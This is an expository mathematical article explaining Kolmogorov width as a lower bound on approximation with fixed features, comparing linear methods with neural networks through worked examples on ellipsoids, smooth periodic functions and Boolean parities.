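# Kolmogorov width as a lower bound on approximation with fixed features, and what it shows about neural networks

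## Fixed features, adaptive features and worst-case error

The Kolmogorov width is a quantity from approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones. Suppose we choose n functions of the input, called features in machine learning, and approximate each member of a class of functions by multiplying the features by coefficients and adding the results. The features stay the same for the whole class, but the coefficients can change from member to member. The width is the error on the worst member for the best choice of n features. A proof that the width is large therefore shows that no choice of n features can approximate every member well, whether they are polynomials, sines and cosines, or functions nobody has thought of yet.

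Andrey Kolmogorov introduced the width in *Über die beste Annäherung von Funktionen einer gegebenen Funktionenklasse* ("On the best approximation of functions of a given class", 1936). Barron's *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993) applied it to the study of neural networks, which adjust their features to the function they approximate. The width has since been the standard tool for determining whether any fixed list of n features can do as well as n trained neurons.

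Here "width" always means Kolmogorov width, and the size of a layer is its number of neurons. In deep learning, "width" usually means that number, as in *Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020). *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) uses both senses within a few pages. They are close to opposites, since a layer with more neurons can generally express more, while a class with a larger Kolmogorov width is harder to approximate with fixed features. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) calls the neuron count "architectural width" and notes that many neurons may compute nearly the same function, in which case the count overstates what the layer can express.

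### Functions as vectors

To say that one function is close to another, we need a distance. Suppose the inputs x come at random from some probability distribution, the input distribution. The inner product of two functions is the average of their product over those inputs,

$$\langle f,g\rangle=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x)\,g(x)],$$

the length of a function is $\|f\|=\sqrt{\langle f,f\rangle}$, and the distance between f and g is $\|f-g\|$, their root-mean-square error. If there are only N possible inputs, all equally likely, this is ordinary vector geometry. A function is then a column of N values, and the inner product is the dot product divided by N.

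For example, let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and compare f(x) = x with the constant 1/2. The mean squared difference is 1/12, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.29. Similarly, a squared error of 0.01 is a root-mean-square error of 0.1. Papers in this area use both conventions, sometimes within one paper. Barron's abstract gives squared errors, for instance, but his width is an unsquared distance.

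Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. The most important example later on is the parities, which are products of subsets of bits. For two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the parities are 1, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. The inner product of $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ is the average of $x_1^2x_2 = x_2$, which is zero. The other pairs work the same way, and every parity has length 1, so the four are orthonormal.

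All this depends on the input distribution, so a lower bound on approximation error means little unless that distribution is specified. If $x_2$ is +1 three times out of four, its average is 1/2, and $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ are no longer orthogonal. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) partly repairs this for unfair or dependent bits by rescaling each parity by the probability of the bits it involves. The rescaled parities reduce to the ordinary ones when the bits are fair.

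The span of a list of functions is the set of all their weighted sums. The span of 1 and x, for instance, is the set of all straight lines. A list of n functions spans a linear space of dimension at most n, and the nearest point of that space to a target f is the orthogonal projection of f, written Πf. The remainder f − Πf is orthogonal to every function in the space. For example, if the target is x² on the unit interval, the nearest function in the span of 1 and x is the line x − 1/6. The remainder, x² − x + 1/6, has inner product zero with both 1 and x, and its root-mean-square size is 1/√180, or about 0.075.

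If the space has an orthonormal basis $u_1,\dots,u_n$, Pythagoras gives the error directly:

$$\|f-\Pi f\|^2=\|f\|^2-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\langle f,u_k\rangle^2 .$$

So a basis function reduces the error only if the target has some component along it. For example, $x_1x_2$ has zero inner product with each of the features 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so its best approximation from them is the zero function, and the error is 1, the same as with no features. Barron's lower bound is based on this identity, as is the more general bound in Hsu (2025), *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*.

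### Linear methods and trained networks

Hsu defines a linear method as one that fixes a linear space before receiving any information about the target, then picks its approximation from that space. In polynomial regression, for example, the user might choose all terms up to degree 3, and the data then determine the coefficients. A Fourier fit with a fixed list of frequencies is also a linear method. Gnecco, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2011), in *Can dictionary-based computational models outperform the best linear ones?*, describe the traditional scheme as taking the first n functions from a list in fixed order.

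Such lists get long when the input has many variables. Let d be the input dimension, the number of variables the function takes. The polynomials of degree at most m in d variables form a space of dimension $\binom{m+d}{d}$, by a formula that Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap quote in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026). With m = 3, that is 286 features for ten variables and about 81 million for the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit.

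At a fixed degree this growth is only polynomial in d. It becomes exponential if the list has to contain every product that takes one of m terms in each variable, since there are $m^d$ such products. Ten terms per variable and ten variables make ten billion features. When the resources a method needs grow exponentially with the input dimension, the growth is called the curse of dimensionality, a phrase that Gnecco and colleagues trace to Richard Bellman's 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*. Counting polynomials cannot settle whether the curse affects only these particular lists or every possible list.

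A neural network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each term is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $w_j$, adds a bias $b_j$, and passes the result through a fixed function σ of one variable, the activation. The step activation is 0 for negative arguments and 1 otherwise, so a step neuron outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary through the input space and 0 on the other. A sigmoid is a bounded function that tends to 0 as its argument goes to $-\infty$ and to 1 as its argument goes to $+\infty$. The step activation is a sigmoid, and the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth example. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), is the most common activation in practice.

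If the $w_j$ and $b_j$ are fixed and only the $a_j$ change, the network is a linear method with the $n$ functions $\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$ as its features. Training normally changes the $w_j$ and $b_j$ too, so the features depend on the target and are called adaptive.

A one-variable example shows the advantage of adapting the features. Let the target be a step at 0.375 on the unit interval, with x uniform. A single step neuron represents it exactly once its bias puts the jump in the right place. Now fix 100 features in advance, with steps at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99. Their span contains every function that is constant on each of the 100 cells, but the target jumps in the middle of a cell. The best approximation in the span equals 1/2 on that cell, which leaves a root-mean-square error of 0.05. In general, n evenly spaced steps leave an error of $1/(2\sqrt n)$ on a target that jumps midway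 between two of them, so reducing the error to 0.01 takes 2,500 features. That is manageable in one dimension, but with many inputs the boundary of a step neuron also has a direction, so a fixed list must cover all directions as well as all positions.

The set of functions that n neurons can produce is not a linear space. For example, one step neuron has one jump, but the sum of two such functions generally has two, so no single step neuron can produce it. This is the structural difference between networks and linear methods. Networks are also universal approximators, meaning that with enough neurons they come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region, but DeVore and colleagues observe that polynomials and splines (piecewise polynomials) are universal as well. Networks could still differ from these methods in how many units they need to reach a given accuracy.

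Comparing methods by the number of units somewhat favors the network, because each neuron has d input weights, a bias and an output coefficient. Barron's version, which adds a constant term to the formula, has (d + 2)n + 1 parameters. With ten inputs and 100 neurons, that is 1,201 parameters, against 100 for a linear method with 100 features. Counting parameters instead of units easily leaves a gap that is exponential in d, but may eliminate a tenfold gap.

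### Why one function proves nothing

It is tempting to look for a single function that networks approximate well and linear methods approximate badly. There is no such function. Whatever the target is, the list whose only feature is the target itself fits it perfectly. In the example above, adding one more feature, a step at 0.375, brings the error on that target from 0.05 to zero. (A step at 0.385 is still off by 0.05.)

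Gnecco and colleagues found the same thing inside the standard proofs that networks approximate well. Those proofs build the network one neuron at a time, choosing each new neuron to fit the part of the target that the earlier ones missed. The chosen neurons, in order, form a list of features, and the span of the first n satisfies the same error bound that the proof establishes for n neurons. So for any individual function, the proof gives networks no advantage over a linear method with the right list of features, though that list is different for every function.

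A fair test has to use the same list of features to approximate many functions. Let F be a class of functions and V a linear space. The worst-case error of V over F is the largest distance from any f in F to its projection on V (strictly the supremum, as there may be no largest). For the span of the 100 evenly spaced steps and the class of all steps on the unit interval, this error is 0.05.

For some classes of functions, a fixed list of features does about as well as any linear method could. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *How good are spline spaces for the Kolmogorov n-width*, study functions of one variable whose derivatives up to some order s have a bounded mean square. They prove that the smoothest splines of degree at least s − 1 on evenly spaced points are asymptotically optimal among all n-dimensional spaces.

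For networks, the natural class is built from the neurons. A dictionary is the set of all single units that an approximation may use, for example all step neurons with any weights and bias. ReLU is unbounded, so Siegel and Xu limit its dictionary to weight vectors of length 1 and biases in a bounded interval. Fixing the length excludes no functions, because doubling both the weights and the bias of a ReLU neuron only doubles its output, and doubling its coefficient $a_j$ has the same effect. The variation ball of a dictionary contains every sum $\sum_j a_jh_j$ of units $h_j$ whose absolute coefficients $|a_j|$ add up to at most 1, and all limits of such sums. It is the closed symmetric convex hull of the dictionary.

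For example, the function f(x) = x on the unit interval is in the variation ball of the step neurons. A sum of n steps of height 1/n at evenly spaced points is a staircase whose coefficients add up to 1, and the staircase approaches f as n grows. No finite sum of steps equals f, but the ball includes such limits. The function 2x requires a ball twice as large.

For a linear method, the ball is exactly as hard to approximate as the dictionary, although it looks far larger. Suppose a linear space V comes within ε of every unit, so that each $h_j$ has some $v_j$ in V at distance at most ε. Then $\sum_j a_jv_j$ is also in V, and its distance from $\sum_j a_jh_j$ is at most $\sum_j|a_j|\,\varepsilon$, which is at most ε. The same bound holds for limits of such sums. So a fixed list of features has the same worst-case error on single neurons as on the whole variation ball, whereas a network represents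 any single neuron exactly with one unit.

A list of n fixed neurons can never beat n free ones from the same dictionary, since the free ones can be chosen to match the fixed ones. But this does not yet show that networks beat all fixed features, which need not be neurons. Gnecco and colleagues point out that some quite different n-dimensional space might have a smaller worst-case error over the class than networks with n neurons. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on the error of every n-dimensional space.

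## The Kolmogorov width and why no fixed set of features can beat it

For a class of functions F, the Kolmogorov width is

$$W_n(F)=\inf_{\dim V=n}\ \sup_{f\in F}\ \inf_{g\in V}\ \|f-g\|,$$

where V runs over all n-dimensional linear spaces of functions. An infimum (inf) is a minimum, or the limit that the values approach if they have no minimum, and a supremum (sup) is the same for a maximum. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, which is how Pinkus (1979) explained it to readers who knew linear algebra but not approximation theory.

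For a fixed space V and a fixed target f, the inner infimum is the error that remains after we fit the coefficients as well as possible. The supremum over f in F is the worst-case error of V. The outer infimum is the smallest we can make that worst-case error by choosing V before we know the target.

Take the class that contains only the two functions $x_1$ and $x_2$, where both are fair, independent bits, and allow one feature. If we choose $x_1$, the opponent picks $x_2$ and the error is 1. The feature $x_1+x_2$ does better. The best approximation to $x_1$ is then $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which leaves a remainder of $(x_1-x_2)/2$, with length $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The error on $x_2$ is the same. No other feature improves on this, because the squared errors of any feature $u$ of length 1 on the two targets are $1-\langle x_1,u\rangle^2$ and $1-\langle x_2,u\rangle^2$. The two squared inner products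 add up to at most 1, so the squared errors add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/2. Hence $W_1=1/\sqrt2$. With two features the width is zero. With no features, the only approximation is the zero function, so $W_0$ is the length of the longest function in the class, which is 1 here.

The order of the moves matters, since an opponent who named the target first would let us use it as our feature.

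An extra feature never increases the width, because we can give it the coefficient zero. *Lipschitz widths* (2021) adds that the width tends to zero for every compact class. A class is compact (up to limits) if, for every ε > 0, some finite list of functions contains one within ε of each member. Using the N functions on such a list as features gives $W_N\le\varepsilon$. So enough fixed features can approximate a compact class to any accuracy, and a lower bound on the width gives a minimum number of features for each accuracy.

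### Choosing a space is the same as choosing features

Wu and Long (2021), in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks*, write the width in terms of features $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$ and coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_n$. They use squared error. Without the square, their formula is

$$W_n(F)=\inf_{\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n}\ \sup_{f\in F}\ \inf_{c_1,\dots,c_n}\ \Big\|f-\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\varphi_j\Big\| .$$

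This equals the first formula because the best fit depends on the features only through their span. For example, the features 1 and x produce the same straight lines as 1 and x − 1/2, so the smallest possible error is the same, although the coefficients differ. Every list of n features spans a space of dimension at most n, and if some features are redundant, we can replace them with linearly independent ones without increasing the error. Conversely, every n-dimensional space has a basis of n functions, which we can use as features.

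So no fixed list of n features can have a worst-case error below $W_n(F)$. The features only need a finite mean square, so they could be polynomials, the frozen hidden neurons of a network trained on an unrelated task, or functions that are very slow to compute. Drawing the features at random does not help either, because every draw is one of the lists over which the formula takes the infimum.

The equality does not specify which features to use. DeVore, Petrova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained Kolmogorov widths* that a best space may not exist, although there are always spaces whose worst-case error is as close to the width as we like. When a best space exists, it may be unknown or hard to compute. The earlier survey by DeVore and colleagues mentions greedy algorithms as a practical way to look for good spaces. At each step, such an algorithm adds the member of the class that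 the current features approximate worst. In a Hilbert space, a class whose width falls like $n^{-\alpha}$ has features among its own members that achieve the same rate, up to a constant factor. But finding the worst-approximated member at each step can be difficult.

Restricting the features to members of the class can increase the worst-case error. In the example with two bits, using either $x_1$ or $x_2$ as the feature gives a worst-case error of 1, while using their sum gives 0.71. In a Hilbert space, restricting the features to the span of the class does not raise the width, since we can project every feature onto that span without increasing any error. For other norms, DeVore and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that this restriction raises the width by a factor of at most $1+\sqrt n$.

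The definition also puts no limit on the size of the coefficients, the time needed to compute the features or the data needed to fit them. This makes a lower bound on the width stronger, because it holds even for features that are impractical to use, and an upper bound weaker, because reaching it may require such features.

### Projection and the linear width

A Hilbert space is a space whose lengths come from an inner product and which contains the limits of its convergent sequences. An example is the space of functions with root-mean-square error as the distance. In a Hilbert space, the best approximation to f from V is the orthogonal projection Πf, since choosing any other g in V adds $\|\Pi f-g\|^2$ to the squared error. If $u_1,\dots,u_n$ is an orthonormal basis of V, then $\Pi f=\sum_k\langle f,u_k\rangle u_k$. Each coefficient is linear in f, so Π is a linear map.

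The definition of the Kolmogorov width fixes how we turn coefficients into a function, but we can choose the coefficients by any rule. So the bound also covers methods that, for instance, set all small coefficients to zero, as long as the features stay fixed. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces* (2024) explicitly distinguishes between these two steps, choosing the coefficients and turning them into a function.

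The linear width is the quantity we get by requiring a linear rule:

$$\delta_n(F)=\inf_{\operatorname{rank}T\le n}\ \sup_{f\in F}\ \|f-Tf\|,$$

where T is a continuous linear map and its rank is the dimension of the space of its outputs. The linear width is never smaller than the Kolmogorov width, because the outputs of T all lie in one space of dimension at most n. In a Hilbert space it is never larger either. We can take T to be the orthogonal projection onto any space V, as Siegel and Xu note, and this already gives the smallest error that V allows. The two widths are therefore equal for root-mean-square error.

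They can differ if we measure error in another way. Suppose the class contains every function on three points whose largest and smallest values differ by at most 1. We measure error by the largest absolute difference at any point, and allow one feature. The class contains arbitrarily large constants, so the worst error is infinite unless the feature is the constant function. The best constant for each function is halfway between its largest and smallest values, so the worst error is 1/2, which is the Kolmogorov width.

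But the halfway rule is not linear. The functions with values (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have the midpoint 1/2, and so does their sum, (1, 1, 0), where a linear rule would give 1. A linear rule must be a weighted average of the three values, with weights adding up to 1 so that it reproduces constants. At least one weight is 1/3 or less. On the function that is 1 at that point and 0 elsewhere, the average is at most 1/3, so the error is at least 2/3. With equal weights the error is never more than 2/3, so the linear width is 2/3. With 100 points, the same argument gives a linear width of 0.99, while the Kolmogorov width is still 1/2.

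In general, the two widths differ by at most a factor of $1+\sqrt n$. By the Kadec–Snobar theorem, which DeVore and colleagues quote in their survey, every n-dimensional space V has a linear projection P onto it that increases a function's norm by at most a factor of $\sqrt n$. Since P leaves every g in V unchanged, f − Pf equals (f − g) − P(f − g), whose norm is at most $(1+\sqrt n)\|f-g\|$.

Widths are also much harder to calculate outside Hilbert spaces. Malykhin (2025), in *Kolmogorov widths of the class $W_1^1$*, studied functions on the unit interval whose derivative has an average absolute value of at most 1. He showed that the width falls like $n^{-1/2}\log n$ when the error is the q-th root of the average q-th power of the difference, for a finite q above 2. This settled the last open rate for the classical smoothness classes in one variable, almost ninety years after Kolmogorov's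 paper.

### All the difficulty is in single neurons

The previous section showed that a fixed list of features has the same worst-case error on single neurons as on their whole variation ball. The same is true for any class and any norm, and therefore also for the width itself. Write dist(f, V) for the distance from f to the nearest function in V (again an infimum if there is no nearest one). For any number a and any functions f and h,

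$$\operatorname{dist}(af,V)=|a|\operatorname{dist}(f,V),\qquad \operatorname{dist}(f+h,V)\le\operatorname{dist}(f,V)+\operatorname{dist}(h,V).$$

The first holds because multiplying a function in V by a number keeps it in V. The second holds because if one function in V is close to f and another is close to h, their sum is also in V, and its error on f + h is at most the sum of the two errors. These are the rules for a length, except that the distance is zero for every function in V, not only the zero function. Mathematicians call such a quantity a seminorm.

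The earlier argument for neurons used only these rules and limits, so it applies to any class F. V therefore has the same worst-case error on F as on the closed symmetric convex hull of F. Taking the infimum over V shows that the class and its hull have the same width. *Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation* (Kůrková and Sanguineti, 2002) lists this among the basic properties of the width.

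For neural networks, this means the width of a dictionary of neurons equals the width of its variation ball. If 1,000 fixed features can approximate every neuron in the dictionary to within 0.01, they can approximate every network in the ball to that accuracy, even one with a million neurons. For a network whose absolute output coefficients add up to 50 instead of 1, the error bound becomes 0.5.

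The equality is even more useful for lower bounds. To prove that fixed features fail on a large class of networks, we only need to prove that they fail on single neurons, which have a simple, explicit formula. Wu and Long bound the width of their class of networks this way.

The argument depends on V being a linear space and on every function in V being allowed as an approximation. If the approximation must also satisfy a constraint, such as belonging to the class itself, the class and its hull can have different widths. The argument also fails for nonlinear widths, which replace V with a curved family of functions.

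### Ellipsoids

There is one kind of class whose width we can simply read off. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be orthonormal functions, and let F contain all sums $a_1u_1+a_2u_2+a_3u_3$ with

$$\frac{a_1^2}{9}+\frac{a_2^2}{4}+a_3^2\le 1 .$$

This is a solid ellipsoid with half-axes 3, 2 and 1. With no features, the worst error is 3, at the ends of the longest axis. Taking $u_1$ as the first feature reduces the worst error to 2. Adding $u_2$ reduces it to 1, and adding $u_3$ reduces it to zero.

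We still have to show that no other features do better. The ellipsoid contains the disc of radius 2 in the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$. Any single feature spans only one dimension, so some direction in this plane is orthogonal to it. A function of length 2 in that direction belongs to the class, and its best approximation is zero, so the error is 2. For two features, the same argument works with the three-dimensional ball of radius 1, which the ellipsoid also contains. The widths are therefore 3, 2, 1 and 0 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

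In general, if the half-axes in decreasing order are $s_1\ge s_2\ge s_3\ge\dots$, then

$$W_n=s_{n+1}.$$

The n longest axes give the upper bound, and a ball of radius $s_{n+1}$ in n + 1 dimensions gives the lower bound. Magaril-Il’yaev, Osipenko and Tikhomirov, in *On Exact Values of n-Widths in a Hilbert Space*, prove the same result for infinitely many axes, provided their lengths tend to zero. A matrix turns the unit ball into an ellipsoid, and the width of this ellipsoid equals the smallest error of any rank-n approximation to the matrix, if we measure the error by its largest effect on a vector of length 1. Floater, Manni and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *Best low-rank approximations and Kolmogorov n-widths*.

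The longest axes are often not the only optimal choice. In the example with one feature, we can tilt the feature away from $u_1$ towards $u_3$. At an angle θ, the worst error in the plane of these two axes is $\sqrt{9\sin^2\theta+\cos^2\theta}$. At 30 degrees this is about 1.73, which is less than the error of 2 that the second axis already causes. The tilted feature remains optimal up to about 37.8 degrees. Tilting increases the error on many other members, which affects the average-case width but not the worst case.

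The width of an ellipsoid containing a class is only an upper bound on the width of the class. The convex hull of the two bits in the first example is a square with corners $\pm x_1$ and $\pm x_2$, and its width for one feature is 0.71. The disc through its corners is an ellipsoid with both half-axes equal to 1, so the disc's width for one feature is 1.

### Smooth functions in 2 and 20 variables

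Kolmogorov's original example was an ellipsoid of this kind, except that it is unbounded in one direction. It consists of the functions of one variable that repeat with period 2π and whose r-th derivative has a root-mean-square size of at most 1. Differentiating sin(kx) or cos(kx) r times multiplies its size by $k^r$, so the class has two half-axes of length $k^{-r}$ for each frequency k. Constant functions have derivative zero, so the class contains constants of any size, and one feature has to be the constant. The constant and the sines and cosines of frequencies 1 to 9 make 19 features. For r = 2, the next half-axis has length $10^{-2}$, so $W_{19}=0.01$.

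With d variables, a frequency is a vector k of d whole numbers. Kühn, Mayer and Ullrich (2015), in *Counting via entropy*, study periodic functions whose Fourier coefficients $c_k$ satisfy

$$\sum_k(1+|k|^2)^s\,|c_k|^2\le 1,$$

where |k| is the Euclidean length of k and s measures the smoothness. For s = 2, this limits the function and its derivatives up to second order. The half-axes are $(1+|k|^2)^{-s/2}$, and the best features are the waves of lowest frequency. The number of frequency vectors of length at most R grows like $R^d$. So n features take us up to a length of about $n^{1/d}$, and the width falls like

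$$W_n\approx n^{-s/d},$$

up to a factor that depends on s and d. Kühn and colleagues credit this rate to a 1967 paper by Jerome. Once the rate applies, halving the error multiplies the number of features by about $2^{d/s}$. With s = 2, that is a factor of 2 for two variables and 1,024 for twenty.

For s = 2, the ellipsoid rule implies that an error of ε requires at least as many features as there are frequency vectors $k$ with $|k|^2<1/\varepsilon-1$. Counting these vectors gives the following minimums.

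| Root-mean-square error | Features for d = 2 | Features for d = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 9 | 801 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 48,055,489 |
| 0.01 | 305 | about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |

With the factor in front set to 1, the formula $n^{-s/d}$ gives about a million features for an error of 0.25 in twenty variables, but 801 are enough. Kühn and colleagues explain that the rate applies only once $n$ reaches about $2^d$, which is about a million for $d = 20$, and that the factor in front shrinks roughly like $d^{-s/2}$. For smaller $n$, the width follows a different formula that involves the logarithm of $n$.

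For an error of 0.25, the exact number is $2d^2+1$. For an error of 0.1 it is a polynomial in $d$ of degree 8, and for 0.01 it is one of degree 98. So the rate $n^{-s/d}$ does not by itself give a lower bound exponential in $d$ at a fixed error.

A different measure of smoothness can change this. Suppose we replace $(1+|k|^2)^{1/2}$ by the largest absolute entry of k, or by 1 if k is zero. All $3^d$ vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1 then have a half-axis of 1, so the width stays at 1 until we have $3^d$ features, about 3.5 billion for d = 20. For any fixed d and s, the two measures differ by at most a constant factor and allow the same functions after rescaling, but the factor grows with d. Among the measures that Kühn and colleagues compare, the largest-entry measure is the only one for which the number of features needed to reach a fixed error is exponential in d.

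If the smoothness s grows in proportion to the number of variables d, the exponent s/d stays constant, and Kůrková and Sanguineti note that linear methods can then avoid the curse of dimensionality. Step and ReLU neurons do not become smoother as d grows, because a step neuron always has a jump and a ReLU neuron always has a kink.

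## The counting argument: too many orthogonal functions for one small space

The lower bound for an ellipsoid came from a ball inside it, but that method gives only a weak bound for classes that contain no large ball. For example, the largest 513-dimensional ball inside the convex hull of 1,024 orthonormal functions and their negatives has radius $1/\sqrt{513}$. With 512 features, the method therefore proves only that the width is at least 0.044, while the true width is 0.707. Kůrková and Sanguineti (1999), in *Dimension-Independent Approximation by Neural Networks and Its Comparison with Linear Approximation*, point out that orthogonality gives a much better bound. The proof only requires counting how many orthonormal functions a small space can be close to.

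### Each feature can remove at most 1

Let $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N$ be orthonormal functions, and let V be any n-dimensional space with an orthonormal basis $u_1,\dots,u_n$. The squared length of the projection of $\varphi_i$ on V is the sum of $\langle\varphi_i,u_k\rangle^2$ over k. Now add these up over all N functions and change the order of the two sums:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Pi\varphi_i\|^2=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle u_k,\varphi_i\rangle^2\le\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|u_k\|^2=n .$$

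The middle inequality is Bessel's inequality. The squared components of $u_k$ along orthonormal directions sum to at most its squared length, which is 1.

Each $\varphi_i$ has length 1, so its squared error is $1-\|\Pi\varphi_i\|^2$. With no features, the squared errors on the N functions add up to N, and each feature reduces this total by at most 1, however cleverly we choose it. The average squared error is therefore at least 1 − n/N, and at least one function does no better than the average:

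$$\max_i\|\varphi_i-\Pi\varphi_i\|\ge\sqrt{1-\frac nN}.$$

Barron's Lemma 6 is the case N = 2n. Given 2n orthonormal functions, every n-dimensional space leaves a squared error of at least 1/2 on at least one of them, which is a root-mean-square error of at least 0.707.

The argument is older than its use for neural networks. Hsu lists several appearances in learning theory, going back to 1994, but does not know where it began. Malykhin (2020), in *Matrix and tensor rigidity and $L_p$-approximation*, traces it to a 1947 paper on matrices by Maltsev and a 1954 paper on widths by Stechkin. He also states that the bound is exact, so the width of N orthonormal functions equals $\sqrt{1-n/N}$.

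To reach this value, the features have to treat all N functions equally. For N = 2n we can pair the functions and use $(\varphi_1+\varphi_2)/\sqrt2$, $(\varphi_3+\varphi_4)/\sqrt2$ and so on, as in *Decay of the Kolmogorov $N$-width for wave problems* (2019). Every function then has a squared error of exactly 1/2. This is the earlier example with two bits and one feature, repeated n times. For other even n below N, we can take n/2 different whole numbers k between 0 and N/2 and use the two features

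$$\sqrt{\tfrac2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kj}{N}\Big)\varphi_j,\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kj}{N}\Big)\varphi_j$$

for each. Since cos² + sin² = 1, every pair adds 2/N to the squared projection of every $\varphi_j$. If n is odd, the sum of all the functions divided by $\sqrt N$ adds the missing 1/N.

Because the proof bounds an average, it also limits how many functions a space can approximate well. A function with a squared error of at most 1/2 has a squared projection of at least 1/2. The squared projections add up to at most n, so at most 2n functions can have an error that small. With a million orthonormal functions and a thousand features, at least 998,000 of the functions have a squared error above 1/2.

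### Choosing the terms before or after seeing the target

The convex hull of the N functions and their negatives is the set of all sums $\sum_i c_i\varphi_i$ with $\sum_i|c_i|\le1$. It has the same width as the functions themselves, $\sqrt{1-n/N}$. Malykhin and Ryutin (2016) call this a well-known identity in *Product of octahedra is badly approximated in the $\ell_{2,1}$-metric*. For N = 1,024 and n = 512, the width is 0.707.

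Now suppose we may choose the 512 terms after seeing the target. We keep the n terms with the largest coefficients in absolute value. Let t be the smallest absolute value among those we keep. The kept ones add up to at least nt, so the dropped ones add up to at most 1 − nt, and none of them exceeds t. Hence

$$\sum_{\text{dropped}}c_i^2\le t\sum_{\text{dropped}}|c_i|\le t(1-nt)\le\frac1{4n}.$$

The last step holds because t(1 − nt) is largest at t = 1/(2n). The root-mean-square error is therefore at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is about 0.022 for n = 512. The best fixed list with the same number of terms has an error 32 times as large.

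*Some comparisons of complexity in dictionary-based and linear computational models* (Gnecco, Kůrková and Sanguineti, 2010) gives an upper bound of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.044 here, on the error with $n$ chosen terms. This holds for any dictionary whose units have length at most 1, orthogonal or not. The lower bound for fixed features from the ball inside the hull was almost the same number, so it could not have shown that choosing the terms helps.

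Fixed features already reach their largest error on single functions $\varphi_i$, while choosing terms gives its largest error on the target whose 1,024 coefficients all equal 1/1,024. Dropping half of that target's terms leaves an error of exactly $1/(2\sqrt{512})$, or about 0.022. But the target has a length of only 1/32, so the zero function approximates it with an error of about 0.031.

### Nearly orthogonal functions and random spaces

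Many useful families of functions are only nearly orthogonal, and some methods draw their features at random. Hsu proved a version of the lemma that covers both. Let $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N$ have length 1, and let V be a random space, drawn without any information about the target, whose expected dimension is r. Let ε be the squared error, averaged over the draws and over the N functions. Then

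$$r\ \ge\ \frac{N(1-\varepsilon)}{1+\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\langle\varphi_i,\varphi_j\rangle^2}} .$$

The proof replaces Bessel's inequality by a more general one. According to Dragomir, in *On the Boas-Bellman Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, Boas and Bellman found it independently in the 1940s. For every function g,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle g,\varphi_i\rangle^2\le\|g\|^2\Big(\max_i\|\varphi_i\|^2+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\ne j}\langle\varphi_i,\varphi_j\rangle^2}\Big).$$

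(Hsu's note has an extra square on each length, which makes no difference for functions of length 1.) Each feature can now reduce the total squared error by at most the quantity in brackets, and the rest of the proof is the same.

The random case needs a separate theorem because a random method could have a small expected error on every target even though each draw fails on some of them. But the inequality holds for the total squared error over the N functions in each draw, so it also holds for the average over draws. For orthonormal functions, a random space therefore needs an expected dimension of at least (1 − ε)N, the same bound as for a fixed space. Hsu uses this result to bound the number of training examples that kernel methods need.

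Suppose that no two of the functions have an inner product above η in absolute value. The sum under the root has N(N − 1) terms of at most η² each, so the root is at most Nη, and

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{N(1-\varepsilon)}{1+N\eta}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1/N+\eta}.$$

This bound never exceeds (1 − ε)/η, however many functions there are. For example, with η = 0.1 and ε = 1/2, ten functions require at least 3 features, and a million require at least 5.

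The number is this low partly because of the proof. If we apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to all n basis functions together, the squared projections add up to at most $\sqrt{n\sum_{i,j}\langle\varphi_i,\varphi_j\rangle^2}$, where the sum over i and j now includes i = j. This gives $n\ge(1-\varepsilon)^2/(1/N+\eta^2)$, or at least 25 features in the example.

No proof could raise the number to anywhere near a million, though, because many nearly orthogonal functions fit into a fairly small space. Suppose we draw N lists of m random signs and scale each list to length 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, if m is at least $4\ln N/\eta^2$, there is a positive chance that no two lists have an inner product above η. For a million functions and η = 0.1, 5,527 dimensions are enough, so 5,527 features can represent all million functions exactly. Hsu's theorem gives an exponential lower bound only if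 the inner products are exponentially small.

### Parities need exponentially many features

Parities of fair, independent bits are exactly orthogonal, and d bits have $2^d$ of them, one for each subset. Hsu points out what follows for the mean squared error. To bring it down to ε on every parity, a linear method needs

$$n\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,2^d$$

features. For 20 bits and a squared error of 0.1, that is 943,719 features, when 1,048,576 would represent all the parities exactly.

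The zero function has a squared error of 1, and achieving any fixed error below that for every parity requires a number of features exponential in d. For 100 bits, even a squared error of 0.99 requires about $1.3\times10^{28}$ features. The smooth periodic functions of the previous section required only polynomially many features for a fixed error. With 100 bits and a trillion features, almost all parities have a squared error above 1/2, since at most two trillion of the $1.3\times10^{30}$ parities can have an error of 1/2 or less.

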